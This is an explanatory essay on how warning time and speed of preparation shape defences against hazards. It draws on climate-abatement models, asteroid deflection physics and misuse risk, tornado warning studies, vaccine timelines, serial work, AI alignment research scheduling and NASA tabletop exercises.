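In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley et al. (1996) considered how emissions could change over time if the world wanted to stabilise carbon dioxide at a chosen level, such as 550 parts per million, roughly double the level before industrialisation. They found that if the target is known in advance, it is cheaper to make most of the cuts later. Replacing a coal plant when it wears out costs much less than scrapping it halfway through its life. Better technology can also make later cuts cheaper, and economists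 discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 spent 30 years from now counts as only $23 today, or $17 if technical progress also lowers costs by 1% a year.

Many people took this as support for modest early cuts. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, accepted discounting and technical progress but disputed the assumptions that energy systems could change as quickly as existing models allowed and that anyone would soon know the right target.

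In their model, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional to

x² + D² × A²

leaving aside technical progress and scaling factors. Here x is the fraction by which emissions are below their expected level, and A is how much that fraction grows in the year. D is the number of years that the energy system typically needs to change. The first term is the cost of running a cleaner economy and the second is the cost of switching to one. Because A is squared, doing the same job in half the time doubles the total switching cost.

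In a simplified case, the world must cut emissions by 40% within 40 years. It can start now and cut 1 percentage point a year, or start in 20 years and cut 2 points a year. If D is 50 years, the switching cost is 0.25 a year for 40 years (10 in total) with the early start, and 1 a year for 20 years (20 in total) with the late start. With both terms included and a discount rate of 3%, the late start is nearly 30% more expensive. If D is 20 years, the late start is about 7% cheaper. Whether waiting saves money can therefore depend on how long an energy system takes to change. This comparison ignores the extra carbon dioxide emitted with the late start, which would require deeper cuts afterwards.

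Ha-Duong and colleagues found that a D of 20 years gave roughly the same results as the earlier models. Twenty years is a reasonable average for cars, appliances and power stations, which last between 10 and 40 years. But they argued that 50 years was closer to the truth, because buildings and roads can influence emissions for more than half a century, and new energy sources had historically needed about 50 years to grow from 1% to 50% of their eventual potential.

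They ran the model with both values of D and with discount rates of 3% and 5%. The table gives the range of results for the cheapest path. Cuts are measured against expected emissions and exclude any that would pay for themselves.

| Ceiling on carbon dioxide | Cut in 2020 | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm, known from the start | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| 550 ppm, known from the start | 3–7% | 2–10% |
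| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, equally likely, known only in 2020 | 9–14% | not calculated |

The average ceiling in the last row is 550 ppm, yet the best cut is two to three times as large as when everyone knows the ceiling is 550 ppm. IPCC's *Working Group III* describes this as a hedging strategy. Early cuts will have wasted some money if the ceiling turns out to be 650 ppm, but rebuilding the world's energy system in a hurry costs far more if it turns out to be 450 ppm and nobody has started. A different formula for the switching cost changed the range to between 6% and 15%, so the result doesn't depend much on squaring A.

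Learning the ceiling later made early action more valuable. With D at 50 years and a discount rate of 3%, the best emissions cut in 2020 was 14% if the ceiling became known that year and 21% if it became known only in 2035. The 21% is close to the 24% that was best for a known ceiling of 450 ppm. Waiting made sense with Apophis because the answer would come before the cost of acting rose, but the cost of cutting emissions rises before the ceiling is known.

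The two sides disagreed less than it may seem. Dumas et al. (2004), which shares an author with the 1997 study, summarises the early research in a way that fits both views. Stabilising at 450 ppm or below requires large early cuts, while above 550 ppm a delay of a decade or two costs little. The two sides differed mainly on whether to plan as if the ceiling were known. Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed, but didn't show, that the three ceilings were equally likely, so someone who considered 450 ppm very unlikely could still have preferred to wait.

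Schwoon and Tol built a model that combines slow change with learning, where clean technologies get cheaper as people use them. They found that the learning had little effect on early cuts and might even reduce them, which counts against the earlier guess that it would make the case for early cuts even stronger.

### Starting with the expensive options

*When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) gave a reason to start early that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Some measures, such as an electric railway, can't be put in place within a year. Yet many earlier models let the world choose any level of emission cuts each year from a list of costs, regardless of what it had done the year before. In such a model it is best to start small and do more as the carbon price rises. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2013) had already pointed out that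 the usual cost lists don't separately show how fast each measure can be put in place.

In the newer model, a planner has a fixed budget of total emissions and chooses only how much to invest each year in long-lasting equipment such as clean power stations or insulation. The equipment gradually wears out. Investing faster costs more per unit because skilled workers and factories are scarce, so insulating every building in a country in three months would cost much more than doing it over three decades. Investment in each sector is also limited, since an economy with no coal plants left can't replace any more of them.

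An investment is then valuable both for the emissions it avoids and for the equipment it leaves behind, which reduces the rush later. The carbon price still starts low and rises, but investment may be highest at the beginning, or increase for a while and then decline.

Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven sectors of the world economy from 2007 to 2030. They gave both models the same emissions budget and the same total discounted cost, and the initial carbon prices were almost the same, at $17 and $18.60 per tonne. In the older type of model, the world spent $100 billion in the first year and immediately cut emissions by 12 billion tonnes, about 40% of the global total. In the investment model, it spent $300 billion that year and cut less than 1 billion tonnes. The second plan would look very wasteful if judged by its first-year results, but most of the spending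 was for cuts in later years.

The best order of work also changed. In the comparison, it could be better to spend $25 per tonne in industry than $15 per tonne in buildings, because industry is more expensive to clean up and its transition needs to be spread out. Starting with the cheapest measures would leave the slow ones until the end, when there would be too little time to do them cheaply. This problem doesn't apply to measures that work at once but don't last, such as driving less or turning down the air conditioning, which the planner can use when the carbon price justifies them.

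Vogt-Schilb and colleagues stress that these figures are an illustration, not a recommended policy, and add that a target beyond 2030 would require more early spending. In the model, workers and equipment are scarce, so it doesn't apply to a recession in which many builders are out of work. The model also treats it as certain that the world will need all of the clean equipment. If the danger might turn out to be much milder, some of the $300 billion could go on things nobody needed, and the chance to avoid that kind of loss gives waiting its option value. The chance of a milder danger was never high enough to justify doing nothing in climate policy, but it might be with a less certain threat.

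### When the defence is itself dangerous

Acting too early can do harm as well as waste money or effort. Schweickart and colleagues warned that a badly controlled push could have sent Apophis into another keyhole, merely postponing the impact by one, two or ten years. If a deflection stopped halfway, the asteroid might hit people who had not been in danger before.

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) worried that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. They conceded that this is harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Only about one of the large asteroids known in 1994 would pass close enough in a given century to make it possible. But if astronomers found nearly all of the roughly 2,000 asteroids above a kilometre across, someone might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send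 it into Earth. One known asteroid could be diverted this way in 2070 with nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons, and Sagan and Ostro knew of no other way to destroy civilisation with so few weapons.

They thought it unwise to assume that nobody would do it. In 1945 Hitler had ordered the destruction of Germany's means of survival, and a madman, a religious fanatic or a careless technician might one day control the technology. Sagan compared the problem to the story of Camarina, an ancient city in Sicily, which Skeptic retold. Its people drained a marsh to improve their health, but the marsh had protected them from their enemies, who then destroyed the city.

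Sagan and Ostro recommended waiting to build a defence, since a long warning would make it safe to wait. They put the odds of discovering a civilisation-threatening asteroid on a collision course during the 21st century at about 1 in 5,000. A survey would probably find such an asteroid decades or centuries before it struck, so people could build the defence then, with cheaper and safer technology. Sagan and Ostro supported an early survey, which would cost $300 million and find over 95% of the large asteroids within 30 years. But they acknowledged that it would make the defence easier to misuse, because it would identify asteroids that could be diverted towards Earth. They also feared that it would reveal thousands of near misses and lead a frightened public to demand defences against threats that didn't exist.

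Misuse adds a term to the waiting rule. It is better to wait if

p × (C + q × L) < c + m × M

where m is the probability that someone misuses the defence because it was built early, and M is the damage they would do. If the costs of building are small by comparison and an attack would be as bad as a natural impact, only the probabilities matter. Suppose that waiting for a threatening asteroid to appear adds a 1 in 10 chance that the defence fails. With a 1 in 5,000 chance that there will be such an asteroid this century, building early prevents a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 50,000. If the chance of misuse is higher than that, building early makes the world less safe.

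Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for philanthropists, argues that misuse is very unlikely. An asteroid is a poor weapon because it is slow, hard to hide, usable only once and likely to harm the attacker. It also has to hit one small target, whereas a defender only has to make it miss. Founders Pledge quotes a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that an attack would take at least months and that nuclear powers would have little use for it. Even someone who wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons cheaper.

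This argument is convincing for ordinary governments, which want to win territory and survive, but less convincing for the kind of person Sagan and Ostro had in mind. That person might inherit a deflection system that somebody else had paid for, and wouldn't need to compare its price with that of a biological weapon. And defenders can push the asteroid away only if they have a deflection system too, which favours either several countries having one or nobody having one. Sagan and Ostro considered having several systems wildly unrealistic as a safeguard. Founders Pledge puts the probability of asteroid weapons at "low" without giving a number, so the risk may still outweigh the benefit of building early, which is only 1 in 50,000 per century.

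The case for waiting is much weaker for smaller asteroids, because they hit Earth more often and the warning may be too short to build an interceptor from nothing. A system that can move only small asteroids also adds little to the dangers of a world that already has nuclear weapons, since the impacts would be about as large as nuclear explosions. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by ramming it with a spacecraft. Sagan and Ostro had left ramming out of their analysis of nuclear deflection, although they thought the same argument applied to it. The long-period comets that worried Nuth and colleagues are a harder case, because Sagan and Ostro expected only a few months' warning of them, too little to build a defence after one appeared. They still opposed building one in advance, because they thought it was beyond civilisation's means and would bring risks even less acceptable than those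 of deflecting asteroids.

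## Does the speed of preparation matter more than the length of the warning?

A few months' notice of a comet is too short only because an interceptor takes years to build. If engineers could build and launch one in six weeks, they could safely wait for a comet to appear, and nobody would have a deflection system to misuse in the meantime. A faster response might therefore be worth more than a longer warning.

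Getting an extra year of warning and completing preparations a year sooner increase slack equally. The argument for speed is that people usually have to obtain longer warnings separately for each hazard, while a faster response can help with several hazards at once.

Suppose a government needs three years to build emergency housing for a city. The sea will flood one city in ten years, a volcano will bury another in two, and an earthquake will destroy a third without any warning. An extra year's notice of the flood changes nothing, because the housing would have been ready anyway. An extra year's notice of the eruption gets the housing ready just in time. Building the housing in two years instead of three also gets it ready before the eruption, and leaves survivors of the earthquake homeless for one year less.

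Once a warning is longer than the time needed to respond, extra warning adds little. A faster response helps even against hazards that give no warning, and it makes waiting safer because people can gather information for longer before they have to commit.

### Tornado warnings longer than 15 minutes

Americans get an average of 13 minutes' warning of a tornado, or 16 minutes for the most dangerous ones, according to National Geographic's *Night tornadoes are twice as deadly*. Someone in a solid house can reach an interior room or a cellar much faster than that, so a longer warning may not help them.

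Simmons and Sutter (2008), in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002. Their data included more than 18,000 tornadoes, but only about 300 killed anyone, according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. Simmons describes the two economists' method in this line of research in *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*. They fitted statistical models designed for counts that are mostly zero. They adjusted for each tornado's strength, path length, time of day and season, and for the income and population of the counties it crossed. This let them compare tornadoes that struck without warning with those that came with 1 to 5 minutes' notice, 6 to 10 minutes, and so on up to more than half an hour.

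Tornado warnings clearly reduced injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths also fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes. With more than 15 minutes' notice, however, expected deaths were higher than with no warning. This result depends on only five deadly tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter don't consider it robust.

Simmons gave Live Science an explanation in which the long warnings do no harm. The largest tornadoes stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they nearly always come with long warnings, but ordinary houses can't withstand them. If a top-category tornado hits someone's house, they will probably be hurt or killed unless they have a reinforced safe room, whether they had two minutes' notice or an hour. Adjusting for strength should remove part of this effect, but the strength scale has only six categories. The way officials measure lead time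 may add to the effect. IDA, a US research organisation, points out that the official average rises when a tornado lasts longer, even if forecasters gave no earlier notice of its arrival.

Simmons also worried that people with plenty of time might try to drive away, although a car is much more dangerous than a house. Tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri had just killed 23 people, eight of them in cars, but he didn't know whether those eight had been trying to escape. He did not advise against longer warnings.

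In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain used data up to 2023 and a simpler method. They counted deadly tornadoes instead of deaths, so that a few disasters couldn't dominate the results, and measured only the notice people had before the tornado began. They found no statistically significant relationship between lead time and the chance that a tornado killed someone.

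But the paper's comparison of lead times didn't adjust for the tornadoes' strength. From October 2007 to 2023, about 2.3% of the tornadoes that forecasters warned of were deadly, compared with 0.8% of those that struck without warning. This is probably because forecasters are better at spotting strong tornadoes, which made up 93% of the deadly ones they warned of. Counting deadly tornadoes also misses the benefit of a warning that reduces deaths from 20 to 2, because the tornado still counts as deadly. The paper, which came out of a research programme for undergraduates, adds no evidence that the extra minutes save lives, but it is only weak evidence that they don't.

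In a survey reported in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023), 55% of respondents said they would shelter at home or nearby after a standard tornado warning. With 40 minutes' notice, fewer said they would shelter at home, and more said they would look for more information or leave. Studies of real tornadoes found similar behavior. In Alabama in 2011, many people followed the news or watched the sky, and began to shelter only when a tornado was a minute or two away.

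Leaving is dangerous for people in solid houses, but it is often the only real protection for people in mobile homes. Mobile homes made up 7.6% of US housing in 2000, yet 43% of tornado deaths occurred in them, according to Simmons. Their residents need longer to prepare because they have to reach another building, so a 40-minute warning could help them. The 15-minute figure averages over people with very different needs, so it shouldn't be treated as a limit for everyone.

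Many warnings were also shorter than 15 minutes. Between 2000 and 2004, 45.5% of tornadoes came with no warning or at most five minutes' notice. Simmons estimated that giving people 6 to 15 minutes' notice of these tornadoes could reduce deaths by 21%. This fits the idea that extra warning time is most valuable when people have too little.

Earlier warnings may also be less reliable, because forecasters have to issue them on weaker evidence. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes kill more people in areas with more false alarms, presumably because residents there take warnings less seriously. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The effect was about as large as that of lead time, so they doubted that forecasters could save lives by accepting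 more false alarms to warn of more tornadoes.

Better equipment can ease this trade-off. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found that radars with finer resolution and fuller vertical coverage detect more tornadoes and give fewer false alarms. Lynch (2026), in *Tornado-forecast system can increase warning lead times, study finds*, reports that researchers at the University of Kansas have tested a system that could let forecasters issue warnings well before a tornado forms. Whether the system saves lives will depend partly on how many people can use the extra time to reach somewhere safer.

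The tornado studies support the idea that extra warning eventually stops helping, at least for people who can take shelter quickly. They provide little evidence about warnings of several decades, because people could build a safe room in that time but not in an extra fifteen minutes.

### A vaccine in 100 days

An epidemic caused by a new virus gives almost no warning, since it has usually begun before anyone identifies the virus. The speed of preparation should matter most in a case like this, because slack is negative from the start and people go on dying until a defence is ready.

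In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set a target of producing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The G7 and G20 countries supported this 100 Days Mission, which also covers tests and treatments. The first COVID-19 vaccines had taken more than three times as long. Britain authorised one on 2 December 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The first vaccination outside a clinical trial followed six days later (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*).

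Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many people a faster vaccine would have saved. Their model tracks how people in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, catch the virus, recover, die or gain protection from a vaccine. They chose infection rates that reproduced each country's estimated excess deaths, then ran the epidemic again with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, day 100. In the second run, every country began vaccinating 232 days earlier than it actually did, but at the same pace and with the same restrictions on daily life.

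In this scenario, the earlier start prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of the total, an average of about 36,000 for each of the 232 days. It prevented the most deaths, 4.8 million, in lower-middle-income countries. It prevented fewer in high-income countries, 1.33 million, because their real vaccination campaigns had already prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could.

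The estimate of deaths prevented is lower if governments lift restrictions sooner because a vaccine is available earlier. If restrictions end about two months after a country reaches its vaccination target, earlier vaccination prevents 5.76 million deaths in the model, and each country has 70 fewer days of restrictions on average. Barnsley and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier vaccination could have changed how the virus evolved, perhaps causing variants that evade immunity to appear sooner.

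A larger assumption is that manufacturers could have supplied doses from April 2020 at the pace they actually reached from December, which would have required more than a vaccine design. In the model, removing supply shortages and strengthening health systems raises the number of deaths prevented from 8.33 million to 11.01 million. In a separate model for Indonesia, *Mathematical modelling of the 100 day target for vaccine availability*, the benefit similarly depended on steady delivery and public willingness to be vaccinated as well as an early start.

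CEPI paid for the study by Barnsley and colleagues, who say they had full freedom over its design. Even if their estimate is several times too high, speed in an epidemic is still extremely valuable. But they assume a vaccine is ready on day 100 and don't estimate the cost or the chance of achieving that.

### How the COVID-19 vaccines came so quickly

The main reply to the argument for speed is that moving fast usually depends on work done in advance. Much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines, for example, was finished before the virus appeared.

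Several of the vaccines use messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of its building blocks kept it from causing strong inflammation. By 2017 researchers working on MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, had found how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used both discoveries. The Oxford team had already tested a MERS vaccine in people, based on the same modified chimpanzee virus as its later COVID-19 vaccine.

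Moderna opened a factory in Massachusetts in 2018. US officials ran large COVID-19 trials partly through networks of clinics that had spent years testing HIV vaccines and other preventive treatments. According to Gavi's *Pandemic speed*, CEPI, founded in 2017, helped fund the Moderna and Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccines.

Counted from the start of work, the preparation therefore took at least 15 years, and 326 days was only the part still to be done when the virus appeared. Nobody had warning of COVID-19 itself or could have predicted its date, but the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and the discovery of MERS in 2012 had shown that coronaviruses could be dangerous. Some scientists used that general warning well.

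Vaccines can't always be developed as quickly as the COVID-19 vaccines were. Researchers happened to have already studied coronaviruses, and the spike protein was a good target. About 40 years of work on HIV have not produced an effective vaccine, even though HIV researchers have had access to the same technology. Responding quickly to every hazard would require preparing for many kinds of hazard, which is more expensive than the example of emergency housing suggests.

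The 100 Days Mission depends on early work of this kind. Barnsley and colleagues say it needs vaccine libraries, clinical trial networks, faster ways to identify signs of immunity, rapid manufacturing and better disease surveillance. A library would let scientists adapt a vaccine they had already studied to a new member of the same virus family. With a blood test that reliably predicted protection, researchers might not have to wait for trial volunteers to catch the disease. Both would let researchers do time-consuming work before an outbreak.

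This capacity also needs continued funding. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Fifth Implementation Report* (January 2026) says that cuts to health and research budgets and the closure of major US programmes have disrupted the development of tests, treatments and vaccines. The mission still relies on a small number of funders. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* reports that the 100-day target is not currently possible in many areas. The secretariat's press release, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), says that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox and Ebola, exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection and access. A country that planned to rely on a 100-day vaccine would be taking a considerable risk.

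People can also prepare in advance so that they can respond faster to a tornado. Someone with a shelter under the house needs only a minute or two of warning. In 2007, two tornadoes killed 21 people in Lake County, Florida, all of them in mobile homes, but Simmons found that none of them died in homes built after stricter wind standards took effect in 1994. Preparation isn't always worth the expense, however. Safe rooms cost $5,000 or more at the time, and Simmons concluded that they saved too few lives to justify a public subsidy.

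### Work that extra people can't hurry

Money and staff can speed up some jobs after a warning arrives, but not all. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genome. Much of the remaining time went on trials. US regulators wanted at least half the volunteers to have been observed for two months after their last dose. Enrolling more volunteers could not shorten those two months, though it could shorten the wait for enough infections to show whether the vaccine worked.

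Serial work is work whose stages must follow one another. Ord gives the example of a skyscraper, whose builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He suggests that deep research may be similar, so it could be worth starting early to avoid crowding many people into it later. But he is less certain of this than of his other reasons for working early. Examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most, and starting early increases the risk of working on the wrong problem.

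Ord refers to *The Mythical Man-Month* by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers and more people have to coordinate with one another. A team of 3 has 3 pairs of people who may need to talk, while a team of 10 has 45. But his claim is about projects that are already late. People who join at the start have time to learn the job and contribute more work than their training took, so an early warning can make a larger team useful.

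Even without any of these problems, extra people can do only so much. Suppose that a defence needs ten person-years of work, including a chain of four steps that take a year each and must follow one another. People can divide the other six person-years however they like. The time needed is then whichever is longer:

- the total work divided by the number of people
- the length of the chain

Two people finish in five years and three in four years, but even a hundred people can't finish in less than four.

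Now suppose one person works for two years before the warning arrives. They can either complete the first two steps of the chain or do two person-years of the other work. The table shows how long the rest of the job takes.

| People working after the warning | No early work | First two steps already done | Two person-years of other work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 8 years | 8 years |
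| 2 | 5 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 4 years | 2 years 8 months | 4 years |
| 4 | 4 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 100 | 4 years | 2 years | 4 years |

For a team of one or two, it makes no difference which work they did early. But if many people are likely to join once the danger is obvious, the early steps of the chain are much more valuable, because with three or more people, early work on anything else leaves them less to do but doesn't save any time. One person working on those steps before the warning can then save time that a hundred people couldn't save after it.

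This also limits how far a rich country can rely on spending its way out of an emergency. A large budget is a good substitute for an early start on the work that people can divide, and a poor one for an early start on the chain. (Climate models with buildings and power stations that are slow to replace have a milder version of this problem, in which haste is possible but expensive.)

### Serial time in AI alignment

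Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, applies the distinction to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *A note about differential technological development*, he criticises researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying their work advances alignment even more.

His simplified model assumes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each. Different people can work on the four pieces at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them sooner.

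If human-level AI is 26 years away, the alignment work finishes a year early. Research that brings AI forward by two years makes it finish a year late, even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of the other work. Soares therefore regards calendar time as the scarce resource, and thinks that many alignment researchers are using it up to advance work that a large group could do later anyway.

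He expects research that depends on finding the right concepts to be mostly serial. A new theory may take years of concentrated thought, or even a generation of researchers who grew up with the old one and can see what is wrong with it. Observing how existing AI systems behave is much easier to divide up, because many people can study different behaviours at once.

One reader objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to divide among many people. Engineering is easier, the reader argued, and technology often advances quickly in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once someone has worked that out, a huge number of engineers could help build it. Other readers doubted that a complete theory was necessary. They thought practical methods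 might be good enough for the next systems, which could then help with research on later ones.

Some steps also can't begin early. A reader pointed out that researchers can mostly interpret the patterns learned by large image-recognition networks, but not those learned by small, simple ones. If research on understanding AI systems needs more capable systems to study, some steps must wait until those systems exist. A longer warning helps with the earlier steps but doesn't let the later ones start sooner.

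How much Soares's argument matters depends on how long the longest chain takes, and his 25 years is only an illustration. If it takes three years, a rush of new researchers could still finish in time after the danger becomes obvious. If it takes 25 and human-level AI arrives in 10, it is already too late for that approach, and saving a year or two won't change that. Delay matters most when the chain is about as long as the time left. Ord's examples from business are a weak reason to expect a chain shorter than 25 years, because companies usually know what they are trying to build. But the fact that a few famous theories took decades doesn't show that alignment will take that long either.

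The amount of work that people can divide can also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of research effort or the means to split up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example it gives of such means is software that lets teams of AI agents work on one project. Better coordination could bring the total time closer to the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. To finish sooner than that, researchers would have to shorten the steps themselves or do some of them before the warning comes.

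## How does the length of the warning change what should be done first?

People with a long warning have to decide which tasks to do first, because an early start helps some a lot and others very little. Asteroids are a useful test case because astronomers can calculate how much harder it becomes to defend against one with each year of delay.

### The push needed to miss Earth

An asteroid hits Earth only if the two reach the same place at the same time. Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so defenders can usually prevent a collision by making the asteroid arrive a few minutes early or late. They do this by slightly speeding it up or slowing it down years in advance.

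Suppose that an asteroid follows a circular orbit at speed v, and a spacecraft speeds it up by a small amount Δv. The effect builds up in three steps:

1. The extra speed makes the orbit larger, by a fraction 2Δv/v.
2. A larger orbit takes longer to complete. The time for one trip round the Sun grows with the 3/2 power of the orbit's size, so it increases by a fraction 3Δv/v.
3. After a time t, the asteroid is therefore late by 3tΔv/v. Since it moves at speed v, it is a distance of 3tΔv behind where it would have been.

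An asteroid heading for the centre of Earth has to shift by at least one Earth radius, R, which is 6,371 kilometres. Setting 3tΔv equal to R gives

Δv = R / (3t)

The table shows the push for different amounts of time. The last column is for one-tonne spacecraft ramming a 4-million-tonne asteroid, about 150 metres across, at 10 kilometres per second.

| Time left at the push | Push needed | Increase if another year passes | Spacecraft needed |
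|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.3 cm/s | 5% | 2 |
| 10 years | 0.7 cm/s | 11% | 3 |
| 5 years | 1.3 cm/s | 25% | 6 |
| 2 years | 3.4 cm/s | 100% | 14 |

With ten years left, changing the asteroid's speed by about 24 metres an hour is enough to make it miss Earth. Waiting a year increases the speed change needed only slightly when 20 years remain, but doubles it when two remain.

The time in this rule is counted from the push, not from the discovery. If astronomers give 14 years' warning, and the spacecraft takes five years to build and two to arrive, the asteroid has only seven years left to drift off course, so the push must be twice as large as one made at discovery.

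The rule is also only a rough guide. *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* (2011) gives more general equations, in which the asteroid's drift along its orbit still grows in proportion to time but also depends on the orbit and the direction of the push. Earth's gravity pulls passing asteroids in, so the shift usually has to be larger than one Earth radius. In the last few months, the asteroid has no time to complete another orbit, so the factor of three no longer applies. A week before impact, the push would have to be about 10 metres per second, more than 1,000 times the push needed with ten years left.

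The largest errors come from close encounters with planets. Apophis, for example, would have been far easier to deflect before its 2029 encounter than after it. To see how common such easy cases are, Sarah Greenstreet and colleagues at the Asteroid Institute simulated 10,000 asteroids on collision courses with Earth in *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (2019). They calculated how hard a spacecraft would have to push each asteroid 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 years before impact to make it miss Earth by 4,000 miles. They confirmed that waiting makes deflection harder, but most of the asteroids needed only a small push, and deflection was possible even ten years before impact.

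Some asteroids needed a push up to 20 times smaller than most others, often because they would pass close to a planet before hitting Earth. The group's conference abstract, *Required deflection impulses as a function of time before impact* (2019), adds that easy cases become more common as the time before impact increases. But astronomers find it hardest to tell whether asteroids that pass close to a planet will hit Earth, because the encounter magnifies a small error in the measured orbit just as it magnifies the effect of a small push. Other asteroids are much harder to move than usual, and Lu (2019), in *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids*, puts the spread in the required push at about a factor of ten in either direction. The rule therefore describes how difficulty grows with delay better than it predicts the push for any one asteroid.

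### Which defences remain as the time runs out

Slow methods drop out first. An ion beam spacecraft, for example, would stay near the asteroid and fire its engines at it for months or years. If it gives a constant acceleration A for the whole time t, the pushes late in the mission have little time to take effect, and the total shift is

shift = 3/2 × A × t²

If an ion beam pushes an asteroid steadily for half the time, the asteroid shifts only a quarter as far, so the spacecraft would need to push four times as hard to shift it the same distance. A gravity tractor has the same disadvantage. With a single sudden push, halving the time only doubles the push needed.

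Ramming remains possible for longer, but it takes more spacecraft as time runs out. A nuclear explosion near the asteroid gives a much larger push by vaporising some of its surface, which drives the rest the other way. Later still, there may be no time for the steps that follow a push, and the only option left in space is to break the asteroid up. King (2021) studied using nuclear explosions to do this at least a week before impact, as an emergency measure if a deflection had failed. After that, people can only evacuate or shelter.

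Each method also needs its own preparation, and there can be too little time for that well before the method becomes physically unworkable. Two exercises by NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show how much difference preparation makes.

### Six months' warning

NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4 After Action Report* (2022) describes the first exercise, held on 23 and 24 February 2022. More than 200 people took part, including federal officials, the North Carolina emergency management agency and first responders from the city of Winston-Salem. They worked through four dates in a scenario about an invented asteroid, from shortly after its discovery to the hours after it struck.

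Twelve days after the asteroid's discovery, with about six months left, the chance of impact was 71%. The asteroid could be 40 to 440 metres across and might hit anywhere along a narrow band around the globe. Experts told the participants that deflecting it was not practical and that nobody could launch a spacecraft in time to inspect it or break it up.

Most of the discussion was therefore about what to do on the ground, and the information needed for that came late. Two months before impact, astronomers knew that the asteroid would hit north-west North Carolina, because they had found it in images taken in 2015, but it could still be as large as 340 metres across. Six days before impact, radar finally showed that it was about 70 metres across and would most likely devastate Winston-Salem and the surrounding county. Local officials, who were used to hurricanes, couldn't understand why they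 had to wait so long for a better estimate.

Participants in the asteroid exercise had to decide whom to evacuate and where to send them. Many care homes, for example, had plans to evacuate residents to sister homes that might also be in the danger area. The only option left in space was to hit the asteroid with a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile shortly before it reached Earth, but nobody knew enough about the chances of success to plan around it. The simulated asteroid exploded about eight miles up with the energy of 10 megatons of TNT.

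NASA listed 11 gaps. The first was the short warning, which showed the need for earlier detection. Others were a lack of long-range radar, no way to launch a reconnaissance mission quickly, little understanding of the missile option or the law on nuclear explosions in space, and only early plans for dealing with misinformation. Most of the things that worked were built for other disasters. Emergency managers already had a national framework for working together, and the county's mapping team could quickly combine its own data with NASA's damage estimates.

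With six months to go, it was too late to start building most of what the participants wanted, so the first job was to prepare the ground response.

### Fourteen years' warning

On 2 and 3 April 2024, about 95 people attended the next exercise in Maryland, including officials from the European Space Agency and the United Nations. Its invented asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038. The asteroid was most likely 100 to 320 metres across, but could have been from 60 to 800. The possible impact sites ran from the South Pacific across North America and the Mediterranean to Saudi Arabia.

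NASA's *Quick-Look Report* (2024) shows how uncertain the damage was. If the asteroid hit, there was a 45% chance that it would affect nobody and a 28% chance that it would affect more than 100,000 people. Participants heard that deflecting it might take one ramming spacecraft or 12, because an asteroid 320 metres across has about 33 times the mass of one 100 metres across. A single nuclear explosion would probably be enough, but State Department officials wanted to use one only as a last resort because of treaty obligations and the risk of spreading nuclear weapons.

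Telescopes could not observe the asteroid again for seven months. The participants sent senior leaders three options:

- Wait for the new observations in November 2024.
- Start building a flyby spacecraft at once, for $200 million to $400 million. It would launch in November 2025 and pass the asteroid in July 2027. If it wasn't ready, it could launch in September 2027 and arrive in July 2028.
- Start building a spacecraft that would stay with the asteroid and study it closely, for $800 million to $1 billion. Leaders could decide later whether to spend another $200 million to $300 million so that it could also deflect the asteroid.

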